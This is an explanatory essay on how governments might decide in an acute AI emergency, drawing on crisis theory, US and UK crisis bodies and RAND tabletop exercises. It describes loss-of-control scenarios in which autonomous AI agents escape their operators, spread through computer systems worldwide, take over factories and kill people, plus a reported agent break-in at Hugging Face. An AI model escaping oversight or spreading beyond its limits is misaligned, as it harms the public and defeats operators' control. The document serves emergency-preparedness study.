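# How Governments Might Decide in an Acute AI Emergency

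## What an acute AI emergency is and who would meet to handle it

An acute AI emergency is a sudden event in which advanced artificial intelligence causes or threatens grave harm, and a country's leaders have only hours or days to decide what to do. Criminals or a hostile state might use AI to hack into hospitals and power grids. An AI system might act against its operators' wishes while they fail to correct or stop it, which researchers call loss of control. A head of government and a small group of advisers would have to decide whether to order a shutdown, whom to warn and what to tell the public. No government has publicly handled an emergency of this size, so most of what anyone can say about such a meeting comes from other kinds of crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and from exercises built on invented events.

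### What makes an event a crisis

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), the political scientist Charles Hermann complained that people called almost any important problem a "crisis." He proposed limiting the word to situations that threaten decision-makers' high-priority goals, leave them little time to respond before the situation changes, and take them by surprise. He hypothesized that leaders decide in a markedly different way when all three conditions hold than when only one or two do.

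The time condition concerns how long the options remain available, not just the number of hours. When the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba, a week passed between President Kennedy's first meeting with advisers, on Tuesday 16 October, and his proclamation ordering a blockade. Hermann still counts this as short. The deadline was in effect the completion of the missile sites, because once the missiles were ready to fire, nobody could remove them without risking that some would be launched.

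Combining the three conditions gives eight types of situation, and a few besides the full crisis matter for AI. If leaders face a grave threat and a short deadline but saw the event coming, they tend to use an existing plan with only minor changes, as the Americans did with the Berlin airlift of 1948. If the threat is grave and surprising but there is time, they search more widely and listen to officials whose proposals had been shelved. If a surprise seems neither dangerous nor urgent, officials pass it from office to office and often make no decision. In a full crisis, Hermann expected the most senior people to decide and skip normal procedure. They have little fresh information, so they rely on analogies and on what they already believed about whoever caused the trouble, and they are more likely to do too much or too little.

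Charles Hermann's essay illustrated this scheme with cases but did not test it. Later work gives it some support. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (2009) studied 81 crises that crossed borders and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they decided. Boin and 't Hart (2007), in *The Crisis Approach*, adopt a rival definition that replaces surprise with deep uncertainty. The difference could matter quite a lot for AI. After a run of incidents, the next one would not be a surprise, but leaders might still have no idea what the system was doing.

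An AI-enabled cyberattack is the most familiar of the possible emergencies. Governments expect cyberattacks and plan for them, so an attack is usually only a partial surprise. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026, the government took online welfare and pensions services down as a precaution. As Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack, but did not say whether human hackers had used AI tools or an AI agent had done the work itself. Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. Pension and welfare payments continued, so the incident fell well short of an acute emergency. An attack that stopped the payments might be one, and ministers might have to meet without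 knowing whether human hackers or an AI agent had carried it out.

Loss of control fits the definition better and is harder to recognise. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should set off an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Governments might therefore have to act before a deadline, as in the Cuban missile crisis, but without aerial photographs to show how the threat was developing.

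Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide loss of control over AI into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and its economic cost falls below the level that US agencies use to mark a national event. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was probably a deviation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. An emergency meeting of national leaders makes most sense for the bounded kind, since a deviation is too small to need one and a meeting could not undo the strict kind. In the first hours, however, all three may look alike. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition, officials will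 both raise false alarms over minor malfunctions and miss real early warnings.

The oddest case is a developer's announcement of a sudden leap in capability. Suppose a company reports that its new model can do nearly all the work of its own research staff. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the threat has no date. Leaders who see grave danger but think they have months to respond would be in the situation that favours a wide search for ideas. Leaders who see little danger would do little about the news. The announcement becomes a crisis in Hermann's sense only if something imposes a deadline, such as a release planned for next week or signs that another state is about to steal the model. Governments could therefore disagree about whether the same announcement requires a meeting.

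### The American and British crisis bodies

In the United States, the president decides and has wide freedom to choose whom to consult. The standing forum is the National Security Council (NSC), which has its own staff. Its cabinet-level Principals Committee, which includes the secretaries of state and defense and other heads of departments and agencies, meets without the president to prepare recommendations. The national security adviser, who works for the president and runs no department, usually chairs it.

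News of an emergency would probably reach these people through the White House Situation Room, which is both a conference room and a staff that watches world events around the clock. President Kennedy set it up after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 exposed the lack of fast and secure communications to the president. *Inside The White House Situation Room*, by Donley, O'Leary and Montgomery, three former members of the White House national security staff, described the Situation Room staff in the 1990s as about thirty people in five watch teams. When something happens, the duty officers check with other agencies' operations centres and telephone key officials. The national security adviser is responsible for telling the president.

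Staff numbers and equipment have no doubt changed since, but some of the weaknesses Donley and colleagues described seem likely to persist. A watch team may know little about the subject of the crisis, and it must keep monitoring everything else. It also has to judge whom to wake and when. They give the example of a foreign head of state who dies in the night. If no Americans are in danger and the president has nothing to do, a call at 5 a.m. is soon enough. A puzzling report from an AI company could easily look like news that can wait, too.

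Presidents can also bypass the standing bodies. In 1962 Kennedy worked mainly through ExComm, a group of about fifteen advisers convened for that crisis. A president facing an AI emergency might also convene a special group, or might turn to the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump announced in October 2026.

Britain's counterpart is COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's manual for crises that need several departments, sets out the rules. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the department responsible for the risk. Grounds for activation include national consequences that spread across sectors and an event so unusual that existing plans do not fit it. In doubtful cases, the manual advises activating COBR and standing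 it down later if need be. COBR has no fixed membership. The prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the secretary of state of the responsible department normally chairs it, and officials usually meet first to work out what ministers need to decide. The ministers' decisions bind the whole government, whereas an American president can reject the Principals Committee's advice.

The manual relies on one lead department for each risk. In the rare cases where it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response until the Prime Minister's Office chooses one. AI may well be such a case. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was still developing its plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The work involves the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture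 and digital department and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. On the same day, the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread wider than those governments are built to handle (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

*COBR (COBRA)*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes two episodes which suggest that the committee can act without the prime minister and can also meet without getting the prime minister's attention. On 11 September 2001 Richard Wilson, the country's most senior civil servant, chaired COBR until ministers could get there, and it closed British airspace at once. In early 2020 it met about Covid-19 before Britain had recorded a case, but Prime Minister Boris Johnson missed the first five meetings. The Institute for Government also records a complaint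 from Andy Hayman, a former senior police officer, that too many meetings leave operational staff running around to service them.

That complaint would apply with some force to AI companies. Neither the NSC nor COBR reserves a seat for a developer's executives, though either could invite them and would find it hard to manage without them in the first hours. The company's engineers hold the records of what a model has done. They can cut off its users, withdraw its permissions or shut down the machines it runs on, unless the company has published the model for anyone to download. According to Somani and colleagues, detection now depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checks. So the best-informed person in the meeting may also have the most to lose from answering frankly, and ministers may want to question engineers who are busy trying to contain the system.

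### Wildeford's "scramble"

In September 2026 Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, imagined a president who becomes alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than all of humanity, and summons the heads of the AI companies together with the national security team. Wildeford thinks the first stage of managing such systems would look much more like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than like the treaty negotiations people in AI policy often picture. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to put into effect, with experts arguing over definitions throughout. The missile crisis lasted thirteen days, and a group of about fifteen people made the main choices on incomplete information while factions in the bureaucracy pressured them.

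Wildeford calls this first stage "the scramble" and expects an interim deal with China to follow it. During the scramble, the president would ask whether the companies can slow down, whether China can be brought to do the same, and how anyone would check. The answers would have to rely on existing tools, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. Wildeford estimates that the equivalent of fewer than a hundred full-time people work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and he expects that number to grow at least a hundredfold once a president takes up the issue. He concludes that specialists should put off elaborate technical schemes, which a better-funded effort can build later, and prepare whatever a president could use in the first days.

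Governments seem to have more to prepare than one reader, who liked the picture, thought. The reader argued that the intelligence agencies already exist and that a list of the right people to call would take perhaps a couple of weeks to draw up. But RAND's researchers found no agreed threshold for an emergency response, and Britain, which has a standing crisis committee and a detailed manual, was still working out its plans for AI agents in October 2026. The reader is right, though, that Wildeford names few concrete tasks.

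Another reader thought the real difficulty came earlier, in getting somebody in power to call the meeting, and doubted that President Trump could be persuaded to do it. I find no easy answer to this in the scenario, which begins with a president who is already alarmed.

In October 1962, photographs of the missile sites in Cuba convinced American leaders that they faced a crisis. Under Charles Hermann's definition, a crisis begins when leaders perceive one, so a slow build-up of worrying reports may never count as a crisis.

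### Where the comparison with 1962 may mislead

Kennedy was dealing with another government's missiles, and he could order his own navy to set up a blockade. A president who wants an AI model stopped has to persuade a private company's executives or find a legal power to compel them, and the company's competitors may carry on regardless. In Wildeford's imagined meeting, some of the companies admit that they have no good plan for slowing down, because rivals might undercut them. Secrecy would be harder too. Kennedy had six days to think before he told the public about the missiles, while a company's staff and customers might know about a failing AI system before the president did.

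Governments would also have less expertise to draw on. Kennedy's advisers could consult government analysts who had studied Soviet missiles for years. Britain has partly built an equivalent in its AI Security Institute, which Narayan says has more than 100 technical staff. They test some of the most powerful models before release, but in autumn 2026 the minister was still negotiating with the companies and the US government to keep that early access.

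The difference that worries me least in Wildeford's own scenario, and most in the others, is the cause.

In the scenario, leaders can bargain with China, much as Kennedy could bargain with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In a loss of control, they would have no such counterpart, and they may not learn for weeks who launched an AI-enabled attack. If leaders under pressure fall back on old judgements about who is hostile, as Hermann expected, they may blame a familiar adversary for something that a malfunctioning system did, and the memory of 1962 could encourage that mistake.

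### What each kind of evidence can show

Recordings are the best evidence of how leaders talk and choose in a crisis. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, so historians can follow who raised an option, who resisted it and when the group stopped discussing it. Tapes don't capture private thoughts or conversations in the corridor, and recordings exist for very few crises.

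Official inquiries come next. Many can compel testimony and documents from several agencies, so they can trace how a warning was passed along and where it stopped. But governments mostly order them after disasters, so they contain little about meetings that went well. Investigators also know the outcome, which may affect how they judge earlier decisions.

Experiments are better than either at isolating a cause, because a researcher can give half the groups a rule for discussion and compare their decisions with those of the other half. But experiments rank lower as a guide to an actual emergency because the participants are often volunteers with nothing at stake.

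Among these sources, only simulations with officials or experts confront decision-makers with an AI emergency on this scale. They are good at exposing gaps, such as a legal power that no participant knows how to use, but weak as predictions, because the designers decide in advance what the AI can do and bad choices have no real consequences.

Memoirs deserve the least weight, but Hermann accepted them as one source for how much threat, time pressure and surprise leaders felt, which minutes are unlikely to record. He also thought that autobiographies and histories of single crises had taught people little about the next crisis, because the writers seldom compared cases. Memoirists also have reputations to protect, so their claims about what happened in a meeting need support from someone else who was there.

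## What officials did in simulated AI emergencies

RAND runs the best-documented simulations of AI emergencies, a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI." Participants play a government's senior decision-makers during an invented crisis. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term that often means AI able to do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Before these exercises, RAND used the format to study nuclear proliferation and then for *Strategic Information Warfare*, which drew on six runs of an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States.

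### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency is the exercise that comes closest to simulating a loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025, each with different participants.

Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Between eleven and fourteen people played the Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the national security adviser who had convened them. Participants spoke for the interests of their assigned departments but did not have to copy any real officeholder. In each of two turns, an expert briefed the group and took questions. The facilitator then led a discussion of objectives, likely consequences and options, including courses of action that the members' imaginary staffs had prepared. The group had to recommend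 to the president what to do.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit American vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed twenty-six people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. The group does not learn who is responsible.

When the committee meets again a week later in the story, it has confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents or knows their goals. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories.

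The four groups differed a good deal in experience:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, though some had been very senior, including former deputy secretaries. Nine of the twelve people in run 3 were junior analysts, and only run 4 had no analysts. A point that came up in all four runs deserves more weight than one that came up in one or two, because the officials in run 4 raised it too.

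### The response depended on who had done it

Every group spent part of the first turn discussing who was likely responsible, because its advice depended on that. If China had launched the attack, participants would consider it an act of war and want an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

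Participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The conflict is clearest over China, since a government can hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait and ask Beijing for close cooperation in the same week. The terrorist and rogue-AI responses seem less opposed to an outsider, because both would call for China's cooperation. In the first hours, a real committee might therefore not need to know exactly who or what was behind the attack. It could make much progress by finding out whether Beijing was responsible.

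A wrong guess could be very harmful. If a group had recommended mobilising against China in the first turn, it would have learned a week later that an AI agent was responsible and that it needed help from a government it had just threatened. The opposite mistake, sharing information about damaged networks with the state that had attacked them, could be as bad. Smith and colleagues do not report how many groups leaned each way, so the exercise cannot show whether officials tend to blame China too readily.

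Waiting for proof was also risky. Participants in all four runs worried about further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive measures, and towards preventive action even if it caused disruption. This uncertainty gave them a reason to act immediately, even though not knowing who had attacked was a reason to hold back.

Attribution was very likely to come up because the designers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and asked the group to decide, among other things, how to respond without knowing it. It seems more informative that participants thought the responses conflicted and then looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible.

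They found three such no-regret actions:

- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command, control and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised;
- making plans to neutralise robots, drones and autonomous vehicles that might be dangerous.

The name makes these steps sound slightly better than they are. Participants meant that the steps would be right whatever the origin of the attack, but they still have drawbacks. Isolating a data centre might cut off a hospital or a payment system that depends on it. Better cyberdefences usually take more than a few days to build, and a plan for neutralising robots is of limited use if officials start writing it after the robots have begun killing people. Of the three, isolating data centres looks the most feasible for a president to order that night, provided somebody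 knows which ones to isolate.

### What participants lacked

In every run, participants wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected but doubted that the US government could do it. They expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects but could not estimate them, so they were keen to find a narrower option than switching everything off. A targeted shutdown requires knowing which systems are in use, which of them are vulnerable and who can turn them off. Participants had no such inventory, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is much too broad for identifying which systems to shut down.

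The companies that make, sell and operate the machines would have to help, and some are foreign. Some participants wanted a physical off switch inside each machine, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. In two runs, participants were also asked what the government could have done beforehand, and they worried that putting shutdown switches in so many products would create new security and civil-rights problems.

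The groups also wanted a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI system very quickly. It would capture copies of the model, trace its origin or owner, judge whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, and develop countermeasures. Participants were unsure where to place it. Many noted that most of the expertise is in private companies, so the government might need a standing partnership with them, possibly including the firm whose model had escaped.

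Only one of the four groups pointed out that agents which had spread this far would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, leaving officials unable to trust their own phones. All four groups had recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, so three of them apparently relied on communications that might not have worked.

China came up again in the second turn, when participants in every run thought cooperation with it would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a private channel on the subject set up before any crisis, so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat. They also feared that China or another state might exploit the chaos, and asked for ways to deter that. These aims are compatible, but communicating both to the same government within a week would take skill.

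Every group wanted to attack the AI agents, but none was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In every run, some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted plans for continuing to develop it during the emergency. Two groups discussed whether to ask the public for help, but did not settle the question. Some participants favoured something like civil defence, with citizens perhaps destroying dangerous machines, while others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

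Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. The designers had chosen how far the agents would spread, but this view helps explain why participants so strongly emphasized having capabilities and plans in place before the attack.

### Whether there was a crisis at all

In Robot Insurgency, 26 people are dead before the meeting opens, so the situation is clearly serious. In RAND's European exercises, the seriousness was less obvious at first. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the sessions with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

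The scenario involved FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer had public backing and state funding. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable competitor appeared with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

The officials had no agreed threshold for when such attacks become a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. RAND's researchers had already found that governments lack a clear threshold for loss of control. The European sessions suggest that lacking a threshold also causes trouble with criminal cyberattacks, a threat governments know much better.

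The model's status as a national champion made it harder for officials to act against its developer. Doing so meant admitting that the government had failed to govern a company it had promoted, and accepting the political and economic consequences. Reluctance to do this may have contributed to the debate about whether the situation was a crisis, although the published findings do not establish a link.

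The officials also had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Public funding and procurement gave them some leverage over the company, but they lost that leverage when the open-weight competitor appeared.

By then, participants had no attractive options. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. Participants disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more broadly, including with possible adversaries. They were more certain about public communication, and thought specific, practical information for the people most at risk would be more useful than a general warning or silence.

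These participants were more like the people who would attend a real meeting than most of the players in Robot Insurgency were. But each country held only one session, and all three used the same scenario. The sessions therefore can't show how German and French officials differ, or whether another group in Berlin would have spent its time the same way.

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a smaller American exercise that began with similarly unclear intelligence. At a Washington symposium on 8 April 2025, participants were told of a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. They later received signs of foreign interference and a report that China might have achieved AGI. Teams played China and American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. The institute published the questions they struggled with, including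 how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but not their decisions. One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. This is one person's opinion, but it fits fairly well with the European officials' trouble in getting started.

### When the news is a claim

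*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND exercise that involved no attack. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company asks for direct government support after passing a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

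Participants first had to decide whether to believe any of this, and then disagreed about what it would mean if it were true. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response and were prepared to bypass the government's normal procedures to get it. They often favoured capital investment, looser energy regulation or giving companies access to sensitive and even classified data. Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead over China in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

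Participants' sense of how much time they had depended on what they thought AGI was, so two people could hear the same briefing and disagree about whether the president had to act that week. In Hermann's terms, only the one who thought the president had to act was in a crisis. More intelligence about the company's test results would not have settled that disagreement, although it would have helped them judge whether the company was exaggerating.

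RAND has also published results from a biological scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, the most in any of these reports. Participants' recommendations depended on whether AI had transformed biological threats or merely amplified them, and on whether to restrict AI models or target the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help against a natural epidemic, so a government could justify them without settling the argument about AI.

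Officials in these scenarios could not check for themselves who controlled the rogue agents, whether a company had really built AGI, or how dangerous FlowGPT was. In each case they had to choose a policy before anyone could give them a trustworthy technical answer. The designers wrote this uncertainty into the scenarios, but participants with different jobs in four countries all wanted an independent capacity to assess AI, so this response was not peculiar to one scenario.

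Other exercises test how officials respond to a known adversary. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one with members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the lawmakers played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Defense One (2026) reports that the participants had to choose which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private firms that run critical infrastructure, and whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. AI was one of the weapons, used for instance to interfere with logistics. Unlike the Robot Insurgency groups, the lawmakers knew whom they were trying to deter, so they could argue about deterrence from the start.

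### Rehearsals at AI companies and finance ministries

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were also privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

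OpenAI confirmed that its teams run preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning that Curi describes is mainly political. Executives expect a public revolt and want to shape the laws that Congress would turn to afterwards, so much of the effort goes into educating members of Congress now. It is sensible for companies to prepare for this, but it overlaps very little with what the Robot Insurgency groups wanted from them, which was help analysing a model and shutting down machines within hours. OpenAI describes its exercises broadly, so they may well cover those tasks too. But if the companies practise them without the officials who would be calling them, neither side will find out where the other's assumptions are wrong.

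On 16 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 countries would hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system, as Colliander reported in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). G7 finance ministers and central bank governors had met in Bangkok the day before. They set no date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

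The drills are meant to test whether the authorities can detect an attack in time, exchange information and coordinate a response. The organisers may invite private banks, depending on the scenario (InternetUA, *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак*, 2026). The G7's Cyber Expert Group had already finished an exercise on 18 May 2026 involving a large cyberattack across several member countries (Bank of Canada, *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)*, 2026).

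The new drills are therefore likely to suit the most familiar kind of AI emergency. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, remarks that the planned scenarios resemble cyber catastrophes that insurers have been modelling for years. Practising them may help a finance ministry keep payments running, but it will probably teach the ministry less about what to do when the attacker is an AI that nobody controls.

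### How far to trust the exercises

The participants in Robot Insurgency were probably more alert to AI than a real Principals Committee would be. RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from national security agencies, people other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. It chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI. A treasury secretary who has never thought about rogue agents might take much longer to suspect one, or refuse to believe the briefing in the second turn.

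RAND's facilitator also had a lot of influence. The facilitator's job was to draw out discussion, whereas a real national security adviser may want a particular outcome. This presumably made the meetings more orderly and gave quiet members more of a hearing than in a real emergency. The four runs were not exact repetitions, because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion.

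More important, the exercise had no president, so nobody had to accept or reject the group's final recommendation, or take the blame for it. Participants could usefully reconsider their earlier choices in the second turn, but they did not face the consequences of those choices. However they responded to the cyberattack, the second turn began a week later with AI agents loose in the world's computers. If a group had recommended threatening China, China was no angrier in the second turn.

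Robot Insurgency also simplifies events by letting players know the cause with certainty after one game week. In a real case, investigators might disagree for months about whether an AI agent had acted alone, and some leaders might have an interest in keeping the question open. The game tests how people decide before and after they know the cause, but it has no turn in which the evidence improves slightly and half the committee remains unconvinced, which may be the more likely situation.

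The findings come from dedicated notetakers' records of the issues participants discussed, and of capabilities and plans that the discussion only implied would be useful. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then identified the judgements on which they thought the decisions had depended. Smith and colleagues report no votes or timings, and no measure of whether one group decided better than another. This method works well for listing what worried participants, but it cannot show that a missing capability would have led to a better decision, or even that it was missing, since a participant may not know what another agency can do.

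RAND's published reports also cover only a small share of the games it has run. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift together describe twenty runs. When the first report came out in October 2025, Rich Girven, writing for the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about thirteen people per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Girven promised a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, and eventually a synthesis of all the scenarios. With hundreds of runs, RAND could check how often groups blamed the wrong culprit and whether officials choose differently from analysts, if its notes recorded this.

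Smith and colleagues propose a more direct test. In future runs, some groups might receive rapid attribution of the attack, find critical infrastructure better protected, or start with a written playbook to criticise. Comparing them with groups without this help would give some idea of which preparations change what people recommend. It would not show whether such practice improves decisions in a real emergency.

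## Why leaders put off recognising and acting on an emergency

RAND's exercises began with the committee already in session. In a real emergency, somebody first has to decide that a meeting is needed. Leaders can put off that decision by waiting to make it themselves later, or by leaving it to somebody else, such as another department, the AI company or a foreign government. A minister who is waiting for a report will at least notice when it arrives, but if three departments have each left the matter to one of the others, nobody may be preparing a report.

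### What keeps a warning off the agenda

Leaders are most obviously short of time. Snyder (2025) compiled the issues that presidents took up at NSC meetings between September 1947 and January 1993, and found that meetings dealing with an ongoing crisis covered fewer other matters. Snyder treats this mainly as a problem for long-term strategy, but it also makes the next crisis harder to spot, because a threat that has not yet become a crisis is one of those other matters. A puzzling report from an AI company could easily arrive during a war and have to compete with it for leaders' time.

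President Truman's NSC met nine times between January and June 1948 and never devoted a meeting to the growing confrontation with the Soviet Union. Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia in February, and in March General Lucius Clay, the American commander in the region, warned that war might come suddenly. Truman was fighting for re-election with an approval rating below 40 per cent. The Soviets blockaded Berlin on 24 June, and Clay began supplying the city by air without guidance from Washington. Truman met the secretaries of state and defense on 28 June and held the first formal NSC meeting on the blockade on 1 July. Sixteen of the council's 25 meetings during the crisis dealt with Berlin.

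Charles Hermann classed the Berlin blockade as a crisis the Americans had foreseen. If he was right, foreseeing it was not enough to get it onto the president's agenda. Snyder thinks Truman's handling of it is hard to fault, which seems fair, but Clay had given him an extra week by acting first. In an AI emergency, the only people able to act before the president pays attention may be the AI company's engineers.

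Clay could not say when war would come, or whether it would. An ambiguous warning encourages officials to wait, because the next report may be clearer. It also encourages them to leave the matter to others, because an official who can't tell whether a report describes a software fault, a crime or a foreign attack can't tell whose job it is to respond. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which employees of an AI company fear that a new model threatens national security but don't know whom in government to contact, or what would make anyone there take them seriously. National security officials in the scenario have heard of the danger and don't dismiss it, but they rank it below other threats, such as China and AI-enabled weapons.

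Even officials who understand a warning may put off acting because they fear a false alarm. If a prime minister orders banks to shut down their computers and no attack follows, the government may be unable to show whether the shutdown prevented one, and customers who could not pay their rent will blame the prime minister. If the prime minister does nothing and an attack comes, the attackers, banks and regulators will share the blame. This fear makes it especially tempting to leave the decision to another department, because whoever takes it on is responsible for any mistake. Officials in RAND's European exercises had another reason to hold back, because acting against a national champion meant admitting that they had failed to govern it. After a catastrophe, leaders may instead fear missing the next attack more than overreacting.

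The most respectable reason for leaders to wait is that they hope to get better information, but how good a reason this is depends on how fast the harm is growing.

### What a week's wait costs

A simple rule gives a starting point. Acting costs some amount *C* whether or not the threat is real. Doing nothing costs the loss *L*, but only if the threat is real. If that has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

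*p* > *C* / *L*

or in words, when the probability of the threat exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

The figures in this example are invented. A government suspects that a rogue AI agent is running in a group of data centres. Disconnecting them would cost £1 billion in interrupted business. If the agent is there, it has already done £1 billion of damage and will do another £20 billion unless somebody stops it. Disconnecting is therefore worth the cost if the probability that the agent is there is above 5 per cent (£1 billion divided by £20 billion). Advisers put the probability at 20 per cent, so leaving the data centres connected would cost £4 billion on average, and the government should disconnect them.

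Leaders, however, usually think they are choosing between acting today and acting next week, rather than between acting and never acting. Suppose the damage doubles every three days, so that it grows from £1 billion to about £5 billion in a week. Since there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent is real, waiting a week adds an average of £0.8 billion in damage. If investigators were sure to settle the question within that week, there would be an 80 per cent chance of learning that there is no agent and saving the £1 billion cost of acting, an average saving of £0.8 billion. That would only offset the added damage, and nobody can guarantee an answer in a week.

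| Length of wait | Total damage by then, if the agent is real | Average cost of the wait | Chance of a definite answer that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £1.3 billion | £0.05 billion | about 6% |
| 3 days | £2 billion | £0.2 billion | 25% |
| 7 days | £5 billion | £0.8 billion | about 100% |

(The last column assumes that if no answer comes, the government disconnects the data centres when the wait ends.)

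A second week would be far worse than the first, adding £16 billion of damage, and the agent would have finished acting by the end of it.

So waiting is right when new information is likely to change the choice before the harm grows much. In this example, waiting a day to check the data centres' records would probably be justified, and waiting a month might be if the damage were not growing at all. But the government shouldn't wait for information that can't change its choice. If a week's investigation lowered the estimate from 20 per cent to 10, the government should still disconnect the data centres, because the threshold is about 5 per cent.

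Fear of blame can distort this calculation even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the prime minister weighs the criticism that would follow a needless shutdown as heavily as a £5 billion loss. That criticism would come only if there was no agent, so it adds £5 billion × (1 − *p*) to the £1 billion cost of disconnecting. The threshold for acting rises to 24 per cent, and a 20 per cent warning no longer seems to justify it.

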